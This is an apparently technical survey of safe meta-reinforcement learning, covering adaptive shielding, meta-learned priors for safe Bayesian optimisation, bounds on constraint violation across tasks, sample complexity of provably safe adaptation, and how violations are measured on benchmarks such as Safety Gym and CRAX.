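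The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Kwon and colleagues trained point robots and cars on four tasks each, with a cost limit of zero. They also trained the policy itself to avoid actions with high expected cost. During training, they drew gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction values between 0.3 and 1.7. For the hardest tests, they added more obstacles and used only values outside the training range, from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5.

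On these unseen parameters, the full method combined high reward with low violation rates in every task. CPO and another cautious baseline also had few violations but earned much less reward. All six baselines received the true hidden parameters as input, so knowing the dynamics was not enough to keep them safe. The shield ran its full check on 7 to 29 per cent of steps and made episodes 5 to 45 per cent slower to run.

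The main comparison did not include a shield with a fixed dynamics model, so it can't separate the benefit of adapting from that of shielding. All the tests were in simulation. The function encoder needed a million transitions collected beforehand by a trained policy, and Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if those data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

### Choosing a prior that is cautious enough

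All these methods need an uncertainty estimate that is wide enough to be safe and narrow enough to be useful. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) addresses how to choose that width. In safe Bayesian optimisation, an engineer tunes a few controller settings, and every setting tried must satisfy a constraint q ≤ 0, such as a limit on vibration. A Gaussian process predicts q for untested settings, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the algorithm tries only settings for which μ + βs < 0.

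The largest gain the algorithm accepts depends on the lengthscale, which sets how quickly q can change in the model. Suppose the model's prior for q has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one test at a gain of 1 gives q = −1. With β = 2 and a lengthscale of 1, the algorithm then accepts gains up to about 1.3. With a lengthscale of 3, it accepts gains up to 2.0. If vibration actually rises sharply at a gain of 1.5, using the longer lengthscale can damage the machine.

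Learning the prior from earlier machines does not automatically solve this. Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues observe in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that meta-learned models are often overconfident when data are scarce. Their method, F-PACOH, compares the learned prior with a plain Gaussian process at randomly chosen inputs during meta-training and penalises the difference. Where the earlier data provide little information, the learned prior stays close to the plain one and remains uncertain.

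The plain prior still has a lengthscale and a variance to be chosen. The 2022 method chooses them using the earlier datasets. It requires the confidence intervals to be calibrated, meaning that they contain the measured values as often as they should, and among calibrated choices it selects for sharp, or narrow, intervals. The search is efficient because calibration and sharpness change in a predictable direction as the lengthscale and variance change. On benchmark functions and a real high-precision motion system, the resulting priors helped safe optimisation find good settings in fewer trials without compromising safety.

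Engineers could also use this test for the dynamics models above, where they often pick β or ε by judgement. But the test relies on the new machine being similar to the earlier ones. A prior calibrated across 20 ordinary machines may still be much too narrow for one with a worn bearing.

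## Do violations shrink as an agent meets more tasks?

Most of the methods described so far finish meta-training before the agent meets a task where violations matter. A delivery robot that moves from building to building may have no separate training phase. It has to learn while working in each building, and its owner would hope it commits fewer violations in the hundredth building than in the first.

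Training the same policy on one building after another does not ensure that violations shrink. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) compared agents trained under a succession of conditions. Agents using CPO forgot more of their earlier learning than agents that combined PPO, an unconstrained method, with elastic weight consolidation. Later training also did less to improve the CPO agents' performance under earlier conditions.

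*Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) was an early attempt to guarantee improvement. The agent learns many tasks in sequence while the algorithm enforces safety constraints on the learned policies. Its total regret grows more slowly than its experience, so its average regret falls.

Khattar and colleagues sought a similar guarantee for CMDPs. On each task t, their framework does the following:

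1. It runs CRPO for M steps from a starting policy φₜ with learning rate αₜ, which produces a policy π̂ₜ.
2. It estimates how often π̂ₜ visits each state.
3. It uses this information to choose the starting policy and learning rate for the next task.

The starting policy is stored separately from the policy for each task, so a new task can shift it a little without overwriting it.

### Why a better starting policy helps

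If CRPO knows the exact long-run reward and cost of every action, the policy it returns exceeds the cost limit by at most

2K/(αM) + 4α|S||A|/(1 − γ)³

in expectation. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and the reward and cost of each step are at most 1. K is the KL divergence between the task's optimal policy and the starting policy, averaged over the states that the optimal policy visits. The same expression bounds the shortfall in reward.

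When the optimal policy always makes one particular move, the divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the starting policy makes that move. The divergence is 1.39 for a starting policy that picks at random among four moves, and 0.105 for one that makes the right move 90 per cent of the time. With the best learning rate, the whole bound is proportional to √(K/M), where K is the divergence and M is the number of steps. The better starting policy therefore lowers the bound by a factor of 3.6, or gives the same bound with one-thirteenth as many steps.

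A better starting policy allows CRPO to use a stricter tolerance η. CRPO only returns policies that passed its cost check, so with exact costs their violation is at most η. But if η is too small, the algorithm may spend all M steps reducing cost and have no policy to return. Khattar and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if η is at least as large as the expression above, which shrinks as the starting policy improves.

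K is infinite if the optimal policy uses a move that the starting policy never makes. To keep the bound finite, the framework assumes that every action in every state has at least a small probability ϱ. This makes it harder for the first policy to be safe, because it applies even to moves into holes. If ϱ = 0.01 and the agent passes ten squares that each have a hole on one side, its first episode has about a 10 per cent chance of ending in a fall.

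### How similar the tasks must be

Khattar and colleagues measure safety by the average violation of the returned policies over T tasks, which they call the task-averaged constraint violation. Its counterpart for reward is the task-averaged optimality gap,

(1/T) Σₜ [Rₜ(πₜ*) − Rₜ(π̂ₜ)],

where πₜ* is the optimal policy on task t.

How far the two averages can fall depends on whether one starting policy can be close to the optimal policies of all the tasks. The measure of task similarity is

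D² = min over φ of (1/T) Σₜ KLₜ(πₜ* ‖ φ),

where KLₜ is the divergence averaged over the states that πₜ* visits. D² is zero if all the tasks have the same optimal policy.

If half the tasks require a left turn at a junction and half require a right turn, the best common start chooses each with probability 0.5, and the divergence is 0.69. A D² of 0.01 therefore means that the optimal policies agree almost everywhere, for example splitting evenly on only one visit in 70. D² is 1 if the optimal move in each state varies between nearly three equally common options.

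D² compares optimal policies, not hazards, so two buildings with identical hazards but opposite goals count as very different, while two with different hazards count as identical if they have the same optimal policy.

*Adaptive Gradient-Based Meta-Learning Methods* (Khodak, Balcan and Talwalkar, 2019) treats an upper bound on each task's regret as a loss and uses an online learning algorithm to adjust the starting point to reduce it. The framework uses this idea to find a good common starting point, with the divergence KLₜ(πₜ* ‖ φ) as the loss on task t. The shape of this loss is simple enough that online gradient descent does nearly as well, on average, as the best fixed starting point chosen in hindsight.

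In an idealised case, the agent learns the optimal policy and the states it visits after each task, and also knows D² in advance. Both averages are then at most of order

(1/√M)·√(log T / T + D²).

The log T / T term arises because the agent doesn't initially know the best starting point. It shrinks to zero as the agent meets more tasks, but D² remains. The table shows the bound for M = 100, ignoring constants.

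| D² | 10 tasks | 100 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Limit for very many tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Going from 10 to 1,000 tasks cuts the bound by almost three quarters when D² = 0.01 but hardly changes it when D² = 1. An agent that started every task by choosing at random among four moves would have a bound of about 0.118, so a thousand dissimilar tasks help very little.

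The constants are large, however. With the best learning rate, the multiplier is √(32|S||A|/(1 − γ)³), or about 1,430 for a 4 × 4 grid with four moves and γ = 0.9. (The paper has 8 instead of 32, apparently because it counts only one of two equal terms.) Multiplying 0.013 by this gives a bound of about 19, although the total discounted cost can never exceed 10. Bringing the bound below 1 would take more than 30,000 steps per task. The theory is more useful for showing what violations depend on than for predicting their size.

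### Learning from imperfect policies

In practice, the agent never has access to the optimal policy. After M steps, it has only π̂ₜ and a record of episodes that many policies produced. Khattar and colleagues use π̂ₜ in place of the optimal policy and estimate its state visits with DualDICE, an existing method that doesn't require knowing which policies collected the data. DualDICE estimates how much more or less often each state-action pair would occur under π̂ₜ than it does in the record.

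These visits determine how much weight each past policy gets. Suppose one policy spends 30 per cent of its time in a square and always moves down from there, while another spends 1 per cent of its time there and moves at random. A plain average would move down with probability 0.63. Weighting by visits raises this to 0.98 by giving little weight to the second policy, which has learned almost nothing about that square.

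The estimated loss can be wrong because π̂ₜ differs from the optimal policy, because the two visit different states, and because DualDICE makes errors of its own. With these errors, the bound becomes

(1/√M)·√(1/√T + ε̄ + D̂²),

where ε̄ is the average error and D̂² is the similarity of the learned policies. For D̂² = 0.01 and M = 100, the bound after 1,000 tasks is 0.020 even if ε̄ is zero. If ε̄ is 0.05, the bound is 0.030 and can never fall below 0.024.

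Estimation errors therefore act like differences between tasks, and meeting more tasks does not remove them. Running more steps on each task removes all of them except DualDICE's own errors. But the rate at which they shrink depends on a function the proof does not specify, so an engineer cannot calculate how many steps would be enough.

The bounds above also assume exact cost values for every action, whereas a real agent estimates them from samples. The paper's appendix shows that this estimation adds error terms of order 1/√M that do not depend on the starting policy, so experience on other tasks does not reduce them. One of these terms has a coefficient of about 300 when γ = 0.9.

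The appendix also repairs a gap in Xu and colleagues' proof for CRPO. A policy slightly over the cost limit can earn more reward than the best feasible policy, which invalidates one step of the original proof. Khattar and colleagues add an assumption that caps this extra reward.

### When the tasks drift

A fixed starting policy is a poor target if the tasks change over time, for instance as floors wear smooth. Khattar and colleagues therefore also compare the agent with a sequence of starting policies ψₜ that changes with the tasks. They replace D² with task-relatedness, V², which is the average divergence between each task's optimal policy and ψₜ.

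The bound also includes a term that grows with the movement of ψₜ. This term depends on either the sum of the changes or the sum of their squares, whichever gives the lower bound. If the best start shifts by 0.1 after each of 100 tasks, the changes add up to 10 but their squares add up to only 1, so slow drift adds little to the bound. A second online learner sets CRPO's learning rate from past tasks, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance how similar the tasks are.

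Khattar and colleagues report a faster rate for this version, with a bound proportional to 1/(M^¾·√T). This seems to be a mistake. Without estimation errors, such a bound would go to zero as T grows even if every task were unrelated to the ones before it, and experience cannot help with unrelated tasks. The proof includes a per-task term only once instead of T times. Correcting this removes the faster rate but keeps the extension to drift, with a bound of order (1/√M)·√((movement + errors)/T + V²), plus the terms from estimated costs.

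Gradient descent also adjusts to changes only after they happen. If wet and dry days alternate, each update moves the starting policy towards one suited to the floor the robot has just left. The upper-level policy in *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning* is better suited to such patterns.

### The experiments

Khattar and colleagues tested their method, Meta-SRL, in four simulated environments, each with a more similar and a less similar set of tasks.

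| Environment | Training tasks | What varies | What the constraint limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | Position of the holes | Falls into holes |
| Acrobot | 50 | Masses and centres of gravity | Swings in a prohibited direction |
| Half-Cheetah | 100 | Target speed | Deviation from a set head height |
| Humanoid | 250 | Walking direction | Deviation from set arm angles |

Every agent then learned a test task with CRPO. The agents differed mainly in their starting policy, which came from Meta-SRL, a random choice, a single earlier task, or one of two plain averages of past policies.

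On the less similar tasks, Meta-SRL earned high rewards and reduced violations faster than the alternatives. In Acrobot, an agent that started with the policy from a single earlier task earned high rewards but met neither constraint. In Half-Cheetah, an agent that started this way had still not met the constraint after ten steps. In Humanoid, it stayed within the limit but didn't learn to walk well.

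On the more similar tasks, a policy from a single earlier task did about as well as Meta-SRL in Frozen Lake, Acrobot and Half-Cheetah. This fits the theory, since any earlier solution is a good starting point when the optimal policies are nearly the same. The similar Frozen Lake grids differed from the first grid in only one square. Surprisingly, one of the plain averages did badly even on similar tasks, which the researchers think may be due to interference between the policies.

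These results are good evidence that the choice of starting policy matters. They don't show that violations shrink as the agent meets more tasks, because each experiment measured performance only after a fixed number of training tasks. A direct test would measure violations on new tasks after training on 10, 100 and 1,000 equally similar tasks. The comparison of similar and dissimilar tasks is also uninformative for Humanoid, because the paper gives the same range of walking directions for both sets.

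Half-Cheetah and Humanoid also fall outside the theory because their states and actions are continuous. The bounds apply only to finite sets of states and actions, and they grow with the size of both. Frozen Lake fits the theory, but its cost limit of 0.3 is lenient. With a cost of 1 per fall, and ignoring the discount, this limit allows the agent to fall in three out of ten episodes.

### Unusual tasks and early mistakes

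Ni and Kamgarpour group this framework with Meta-CPO because its guarantee also applies to an average over tasks. An average excess of 0.013 over 1,000 tasks adds up to 13. One task could account for all of it, which would be a very large violation, and the violation could be even larger if costs below the limit on other tasks offset it.

Experience can even weaken the guarantee on an unusual task. When most tasks are alike, the best learning rate is small, because CRPO rarely has to move far from the starting policy. Suppose the average divergence is 0.017, but a new task has a divergence of 4.6 because the starting policy gives each necessary move a probability of 0.01. The bound for this task is 1.8, about 137 times the average bound of 0.013. An agent that started by choosing at random among four moves, with a learning rate set to match, would have a bound of 0.118 on the same task. These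 are bounds, not measured violations, but they suggest that a robot used to dry floors could do worse on its first icy floor than a robot with no experience.

The proof shows only that roughly half of the M policies CRPO tries along the way pass the cost check, or fewer if some policies over the limit earn unusually high rewards. With M = 100, the agent could therefore run 50 or more policies that fail the check. The check's tolerance becomes stricter as the starting policy improves, but the share guaranteed to pass does not rise with the number of tasks.

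Finally, the agent must be able to detect when one task ends and the next begins. Khattar and colleagues contrast this setting with a harder one in which each episode may come from a different, unidentified task. In the worst case, learning a good policy in that harder setting takes exponentially many episodes. A robot can detect that it has moved to a new building, but it may not detect that its task has changed when the floor gets wet halfway through the day.

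## How much experience does provably safe adaptation need?

The guarantee of Khattar and colleagues is an average over tasks, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how long a robot will need on the next floor, or whether it will be safe there. Ni and Kamgarpour (ICML 2026) prove a bound on how much experience their agent needs to get close to the best reward on a single new task. With high probability, every policy the agent runs on that task is feasible.

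The agent picks a policy from a set prepared in advance instead of learning a new one on the task. This idea comes from Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), who studied the problem without constraints in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*. Their agent runs the stored policy with the highest predicted reward and discards it if the actual reward doesn't match the prediction. That is too risky under a constraint, because the best policy for one floor may cause falls on another. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore add a policy that is feasible on every task and let the agent move away from it gradually.

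### Preparing the candidates

Training takes place in simulation and has four steps:

1. Sample a large number of tasks from the distribution.
2. Select a smaller set of representative tasks, so that nearly every sampled task is within a distance r of one of them. As before, distance means the largest difference in any part of the task. If the sample is too small to show that the set covers the distribution, double it and start again.
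3. Compute a near-optimal policy for each representative task. These policies are the candidates.
4. Compute one safe policy that stays below the cost limit by at least ξ on every representative task. Such a policy exists under the simultaneous Slater condition.

The algorithm also records each candidate's expected reward and safety margin on its own task, and the safe policy's on every representative task. The agent later checks these predictions.

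On a new task within r of a representative one, any policy's total reward and cost differ from the recorded values by at most rL. The constant L, which also limits how much of its margin the shared safe policy can lose on a new task, is 190 for γ = 0.9. Differences in the cost of each step contribute 10 of this, because they add up over the episode. The other 180 comes from differences in the transition probabilities, which can put the agent in a different state and so change all the costs that follow.

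### Why the first trial is safe

The agent starts with the candidate policy that has the highest predicted reward. Before each episode, it chooses this candidate with probability α and the safe policy otherwise, then runs the chosen policy for the whole episode. The expected cost of this mixture is therefore a weighted average of the two policies' expected costs. The weight α starts at 0, so the first trial uses only the safe policy.

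Once enough episodes have confirmed the predictions for the safe policy, the agent raises the weight to

α = v/(v + 2/(1 − γ)),

where v is the safe policy's predicted margin. (The full formula also has small corrections for r.) With γ = 0.9 and v = 1, the weight is 1/21.

The agent has not yet tried the candidate, so the formula allows for the worst case. Ni and Kamgarpour scale costs so that no policy can exceed the limit by more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. If the candidate is that bad, its margin is −10 and the mixture's margin is (20/21) × 1 − (1/21) × 10, or about 0.48, so the mixture is still feasible. The formula leaves this 0.48 because the trials so far show only that the safe policy's real margin is at least half the predicted one. If it is exactly half, the mixture's margin is zero.

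Later increases in α use the fact that the mixture's margin is linear in α. Suppose the candidate's predicted cost is exactly at the limit. After a round of trials with α = 1/21, the agent has a lower bound of 0.476 on the mixture's margin and an upper bound of 1.5 on the safe policy's margin. A line through these two points reaches zero at α = 0.070, so this is the next weight. When r is tiny, each further increase multiplies the odds of running the candidate by 1.5.

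The speed of these increases depends on a constant, C_l = 2/3 + (4L + 9)r/(3v), which must be below 1 for the weight to grow. The main text of the January 2026 preprint omits the factor r (written ε there), but the appendix includes it. Without r, C_l would be about 257 in this example and the weight would stay at zero. The proof requires the appendix version, so the omission looks like a misprint and does not affect the guarantee.

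After every episode, the agent compares the average reward and cost with the predictions. If either differs from its prediction by more than chance and the distance r can explain, the agent discards the candidate, returns the weight to zero and tries the candidate with the next-highest predicted reward. With high probability, it never discards the candidate computed for the representative task nearest to the real one. The candidate on trial therefore always has a predicted reward close to the best possible or higher, and if its results keep matching the predictions, it is nearly optimal, even if the agent has misidentified the task.

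The guarantee applies to the mixture, which Ni and Kamgarpour count as a single policy. In the worst case above, one episode in 21 runs a candidate whose expected cost is 10 over the limit, and the cautious episodes offset the excess. This may be acceptable for battery wear. If the cost represents collisions with people, an engineer might want each of the two policies to meet the cost limit on its own, which the theorem does not guarantee.

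### The sample bound

Let ε be the largest acceptable shortfall in reward compared with the best feasible policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent needs at most

ξ⁻² · ε⁻² · (1 − γ)⁻⁵ · N(r), with r = ξε(1 − γ)³,

time steps on the new task. N(r) is the covering number of the task distribution, the smallest number of tasks such that a newly drawn task is within r of at least one of them with probability 1 − δ.

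- **ε⁻²** reflects the usual behaviour of averages. Halving the error takes four times as much data.
- **ξ⁻²** appears because a small margin leaves little room for mistakes. The agent has to measure costs more precisely before each increase in the weight.
- **(1 − γ)⁻⁵** is the effect of long episodes. Four of the five powers come from the number of episodes, because total rewards and costs vary more when they accumulate for longer, and the fifth comes from the length of each episode.
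- **N(r)** counts the candidates that the agent may have to try and reject.

The distance r depends on ε because the candidates are not exactly right for the new task. The agent can therefore lose reward of order r/(ξ(1 − γ)³) in every episode, however many it runs, so the representative tasks have to be close enough together to keep this loss below ε.

For example, take γ = 0.9, a margin of 1 and ε = 0.5, which is 5 per cent of the largest possible total reward. Then r is 0.0005. If the tasks differ in one quantity, such as the probability of slipping, that varies over a range of 0.1, then 100 representative tasks cover the range and the bound is 40 million time steps. Halving ε quadruples the factor ε⁻² and doubles the covering number, so the bound rises to 320 million.

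### Can any algorithm do better?

Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound, showing that for some families of tasks every algorithm needs at least this many samples, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, a branching path leads to many gates, and the tasks differ only in a transition probability behind one of the gates. The agent can't learn about one gate from data on another, so it has to test them all.

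The lower bound holds even for algorithms that can place the agent in any state of the new task and break the constraint freely while learning, as long as the final policy is feasible. In the hardest families, keeping every trial feasible therefore adds at most a logarithmic factor to the data needed.

Most of the extra data is needed to keep the final policy strictly within the cost limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) shows this for an agent that learns a single task from scratch. Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, H the number of steps in an episode, and ζ the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the limit. If the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the paper's algorithm needs about SAH³/ε² episodes, the same as learning without any constraint. If the policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number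 rises to SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²). This is H²/ζ² times as many episodes, or 100 times as many for ten steps and a margin of 1.

The same ratio appears in meta-learning. Ni and Kamgarpour analyse a version of their algorithm that leaves out the safe policy and runs each candidate directly. Its bound on lost reward is ξ(1 − γ) times that of the full algorithm, so it needs only ξ²(1 − γ)² times as many episodes, or 1 per cent as many when γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1. But it can violate the constraint whenever it tries an unsuitable candidate, and its total violation may keep growing.

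The lower bound need not hold for every family of tasks. A robot that can detect how slippery a floor is from one footstep could discard most of its candidates at once. Earlier methods for meta-reinforcement learning without constraints need less data when tasks are easy to tell apart, and Ni and Kamgarpour suggest extending their own method to take advantage of this.

### When does meta-training help?

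The natural comparison is with an agent that has no meta-training but also keeps every trial feasible. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, the best bound for a method that learns a model of the task belongs to DOPE+, at

ξ⁻² · ε⁻² · (1 − γ)⁻⁶ · S²A.

Meta-training therefore replaces S²A/(1 − γ) with the covering number. On a 7 × 7 grid with four moves and γ = 0.9, S²A/(1 − γ) is about 96,000, so meta-training has the smaller bound if fewer than 96,000 representative tasks cover the distribution. The bound for LB-SGD, which does not learn a model, does not depend on the number of states, but it grows as ε⁻⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as much data.

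The figure of 96,000 is probably too favorable to meta-training, because nobody has shown that safe learning from scratch needs S²A samples. The lower bound for a single task, which Liu and colleagues quote, grows only with SA/(1 − γ)⁵. Their algorithm has the same dependence on S and A, but it guarantees feasibility only for the final policy. If a future algorithm reached the lower bound while keeping every trial feasible, meta-training on this grid would have an advantage only if the covering number were below SA, which is 196.

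Covering numbers grow quickly with the number of unknown quantities. Suppose each unknown varies over a range of 0.1 and affects a different part of the task, with r = 0.0005 as before. One unknown requires 100 representative tasks, two require 10,000, and three require a million. With three unknowns, even DOPE+ has a better bound on the small grid than a meta-trained agent. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when tasks are spread evenly over many dimensions.

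A distribution concentrated around typical values requires fewer candidates, but the number can still grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. For a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ and k unknowns, the covering number grows roughly as (σ/r)ᵏ, so a smaller σ reduces the base but not the exponent. A robot whose payload, friction and motor strength are all uncertain may therefore need a huge set of candidates even if extreme values are rare. The count is much lower if a few distinct tasks account for nearly all the probability, for instance if a delivery robot meets only five types of floor.

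Requiring more accuracy also shrinks the advantage. r falls with ε, and if the tasks vary continuously, the covering number keeps rising while the numbers of states and actions stay the same. At some point learning from scratch has the better bound. Ye and colleagues prove a related result for the unconstrained case. For some families of tasks, even an agent that knows the exact task distribution can reduce its total lost reward by at most a factor of 16 in the long run. Experience on the new task accumulates and eventually matters more than the agent's fixed knowledge from training, so meta-training is most useful in the early episodes.

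### The gridworld test

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on the same 7 × 7 grid they used to retest Xu and Zhu's method. They drew each task's noise level from a normal distribution centred on 0.3 with a spread parameter of 0.03, cut off at 0 and 0.5. The algorithm stayed safe and had about half the regret of the best baseline.

The cost limit of 1.5 allows some mistakes. Entering an unsafe cell incurs a cost of 10, which discounting reduces to about 5.9 if the entry happens after five steps. A feasible policy can therefore make one such entry in a quarter of its episodes.

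The test suits the method well. The model of every training task was known exactly, so linear programming could compute each candidate. Ni and Kamgarpour checked whether two tasks were close by comparing their noise levels. The agent had to identify only one unknown number, while DOPE+ had to estimate the transition probabilities of the whole grid. Halving the regret shows that stored candidates can save a lot of learning when the family of tasks is simple. It is not evidence about robots with continuous movements, where the candidates, their predicted costs and the distances between tasks would all be estimates.

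### How large are the constants?

The safety proof requires (8L + 18)r ≤ ξ. For γ = 0.9 and a margin of ξ = 1, r can be at most about 0.00065. One floor therefore could not represent another if their probabilities of slipping differed by a tenth of a percentage point.

Even this value of r is too large for good performance. The weight on the candidate cannot exceed 1 − (4L + 9)r/v, which is one half when r is 0.00065 and v is 1, so the agent would run the cautious policy in at least half its episodes forever. A weight of 0.99 requires r to be below 0.000013.

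Before each increase in the weight, the agent must also run at least 32 ln(4K/δ)/((1 − γ)²m²) episodes with the current mixture, where K is the total number of episodes planned and m is the mixture's predicted margin. If the candidate uses its whole cost allowance, as the best policy often does, m shrinks as the weight grows, so each further increase requires more episodes. The table shows the total episodes required for a correct candidate with γ = 0.9, v = 1, K = 10 million, δ = 0.01 and a negligible r.

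| Weight on the candidate | Episodes needed to reach it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71,000 |
| 0.20 | 415,000 |
| 0.56 | 1.1 million |
| 0.91 | 9.1 million |

An agent that tries a wrong candidate first must start again from zero with the next one. The margin matters even more. If the gridworld's costs are rescaled so that the largest is 1, the limit becomes 0.15, and no policy's margin can exceed it. With the same K and δ, the agent would have to run the safe policy about three million times before it could try a candidate once.

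The amount of training is similarly large. The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − 26δ − 9δ ln N(r), where N(r) is the covering number. If N(r) is 100, setting δ to 0.01 guarantees a probability of only 33 per cent. Raising that to 95 per cent requires a δ of about 0.0007, and the algorithm would then start by sampling about 95 million tasks.

These numbers come from worst-case inequalities, and a real agent could probably raise the weight much sooner without breaking the constraint. An engineer could keep the procedure and replace the theoretical trial lengths with shorter ones tuned in simulation. The proof would no longer apply to the result, but the agent would still start with the safe policy and give an untested candidate only a small share of the episodes.

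## How are violations during adaptation measured?

Adapting with a proof of safety takes too many episodes for most robots, so engineers have to choose between methods mainly by their experimental results. These results are hard to compare because researchers count violations differently, and a method can look safe by one measure and unsafe by another.

### Six measures

Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 5 per episode, and its first five episodes on a new task cost 12, 8, 6, 4 and 3. The robot ends up within the limit, but its first three episodes exceed the limit by a total of 11.

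| Measure | Example | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | The guarantee of Cho and Sun | Violations while adapting |
| Cost of each episode while adapting | Moeini and colleagues | Bad tasks, if the curve is an average over tasks |
| Highest cost on any test task | Xu and Zhu | How many tasks exceed the limit |
| Number of unsafe time steps | Li and colleagues | How serious each violation is |
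| Total violations over learning | Luo and colleagues | Whether the agent improves |
| Average excess over the limit | Khattar and colleagues | Bad tasks offset by cautious ones |

The last measure can hide violations the most, because costs below the limit count as negative excesses and offset the positive ones. If the cost is 1 below the limit on nine tasks and 9 above it on a tenth, the average excess is zero. Counting costs below the limit as zero excess raises the average to 0.9, and the highest excess on any task is 9.

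*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, counts only excesses. One of its measures is the average excess during training as a fraction of the limit. For the robot above, the same calculation gives 11/(5 × 5) = 0.44. In one CRAX task, a humanoid robot has to stay below a speed limit. All four tracked methods met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it along the way. One of those three, P3O, had an average excess larger than the cost limit.

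The highest cost over the test tasks can reveal a single bad task, but it tends to rise with the number of tasks tested, so a maximum over 10 tasks is not comparable with a maximum over 100. Counting unsafe steps ignores how far each step exceeds the limit. When the speed limit is 1.5, a step at 1.51 counts as much as a step at 3.

The cost of one episode also doesn't reliably show whether a policy is feasible, because the usual constraint limits an expected cost. An agent may occasionally fall under a feasible policy, or go many episodes without falling under an infeasible one. In a simulator, researchers can estimate the expected cost by copying the agent at each stage of adaptation and running the copy for many extra episodes, whose data the original agent never receives.

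### How much does a clean record prove?

An agent that adapts to 30 independent test tasks without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as about 9.5 per cent of tasks, at 95 per cent confidence. If its chance of a violation on a new task is p, it gets through all 30 with probability (1 − p)³⁰, which is 5 per cent when p is about 0.095. With 100 violation-free tasks the upper limit falls to about 3 per cent, and getting it below 1 per cent takes 299.

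Li and colleagues used 30 test tasks in their target-speed experiment, and Ni and Kamgarpour used ten on their grid. Observing no violations on ten tasks is consistent with a true rate of violations on 26 per cent of tasks. Running more episodes on the same ten tasks improves the cost estimates for those tasks but adds little evidence about other tasks.

### The worst tenth of episodes

A task can also have a low average cost even if a few episodes have very high costs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measures these episodes with conditional value at risk, here the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes. If 90 episodes have a cost of 0 and 10 have a cost of 100, the average is 10, well within a limit of 25, but the conditional value at risk is 100.

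One study trained five standard safe reinforcement learning algorithms on three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes. On the easiest task, CPO had an average cost of 19, but its cost in the worst tenth of episodes was 139. Every algorithm exceeded the limit in its worst tenth of episodes on every task where it was tested, with costs from 110 to 455, or 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit.

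Each estimate uses only ten episodes per training run, and one result comes from a single run. The hazards also moved between episodes, so the tail reflects both bad luck and difficult layouts. A test of meta-learning could separate the two effects by running many episodes on each layout.

### Speed limits and hidden obstacles

The most common benchmarks are Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its 2023 successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot moves towards goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists events that incur a cost, including touching a hazard, displacing one and leaving the safe region. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual settings as 1,000 steps per episode, a cost limit of 25, and simulated lidar that shows the robot where the hazards are.

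In the velocity tasks, a simulated cheetah, ant or other walker earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. Over a 1,000-step episode, a cost limit of 25 allows it to speed on 2.5 per cent of steps. This limit applies to the undiscounted total, whereas most of the theorems bound discounted cost. Twenty-five violations spread evenly over the episode have a discounted cost of only 2 or 3 when γ = 0.99, so we can infer little about one total from a bound on the other.

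Researchers turn such environments into a family of tasks by varying features such as the layout of hazards, the target speed or the forbidden behaviour. In gridworlds, they move the holes or change how often the agent moves in a direction it didn't choose.

Which ability the test measures depends on what varies between tasks. If the speed limit is the same in every task, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues, a simulated cheetah needs no information about the new task to stay safe. Similarly, a robot with lidar can use a single rule for steering around visible hazards in any layout.

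Hidden obstacles require exploration and memory. Moeini and colleagues removed the lidar from their navigation tasks, so the robot discovers an obstacle only by incurring a cost. In their gridworld version, the agent has 50 episodes to learn the locations of 25 obstacles on a 9 × 9 grid. If the obstacles were spread evenly, each new square would contain one with probability 0.31, and an agent that crossed four new squares would hit an average of 1.2 obstacles, which is above the strictest limit the researchers tested, 1. To meet this limit in the first episode, the agent has to explore less, for instance by staying near its starting square.

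Tetteh and Fleming's experiments suggest that the two kinds of task also differ in how easily an agent can avoid very costly episodes. In 38 training runs on navigation tasks with many hazards, they tried four kinds of stricter constraint. As the constraints tightened, rewards fell to almost nothing, but the worst-tenth cost stayed above roughly 130. On the two speed-limit tasks where the worst episodes had initially been most costly, several methods, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower limit, brought the worst-tenth cost within the cost limit and kept a high reward. The researchers' explanation is that a runner can often complete a safe episode with a high reward, while a navigating robot rarely does.

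Speed-limit tasks also involve less chance. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) notes that the velocity environments are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. Its experiments added noise to every action because there was otherwise little risk to manage.

Some tasks hardly test safety. In two of the eight CRAX tasks at the easiest level, an agent that ignored cost still stayed within the limit. A low cost on such a task is no evidence that a safety method works, so researchers should always include an unconstrained agent for comparison.

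### Choices that change the result

Reported violation counts may not cover all of adaptation. Luo and colleagues don't count the violations in the dataset for adapting the safety critic. Li and colleagues describe an agent that first gathers context and then moves to "formal deployment or evaluation", but they don't state whether their violation counts include the first phase. Their graphs also show how test performance changes over meta-training, not from one episode to the next on a new task.

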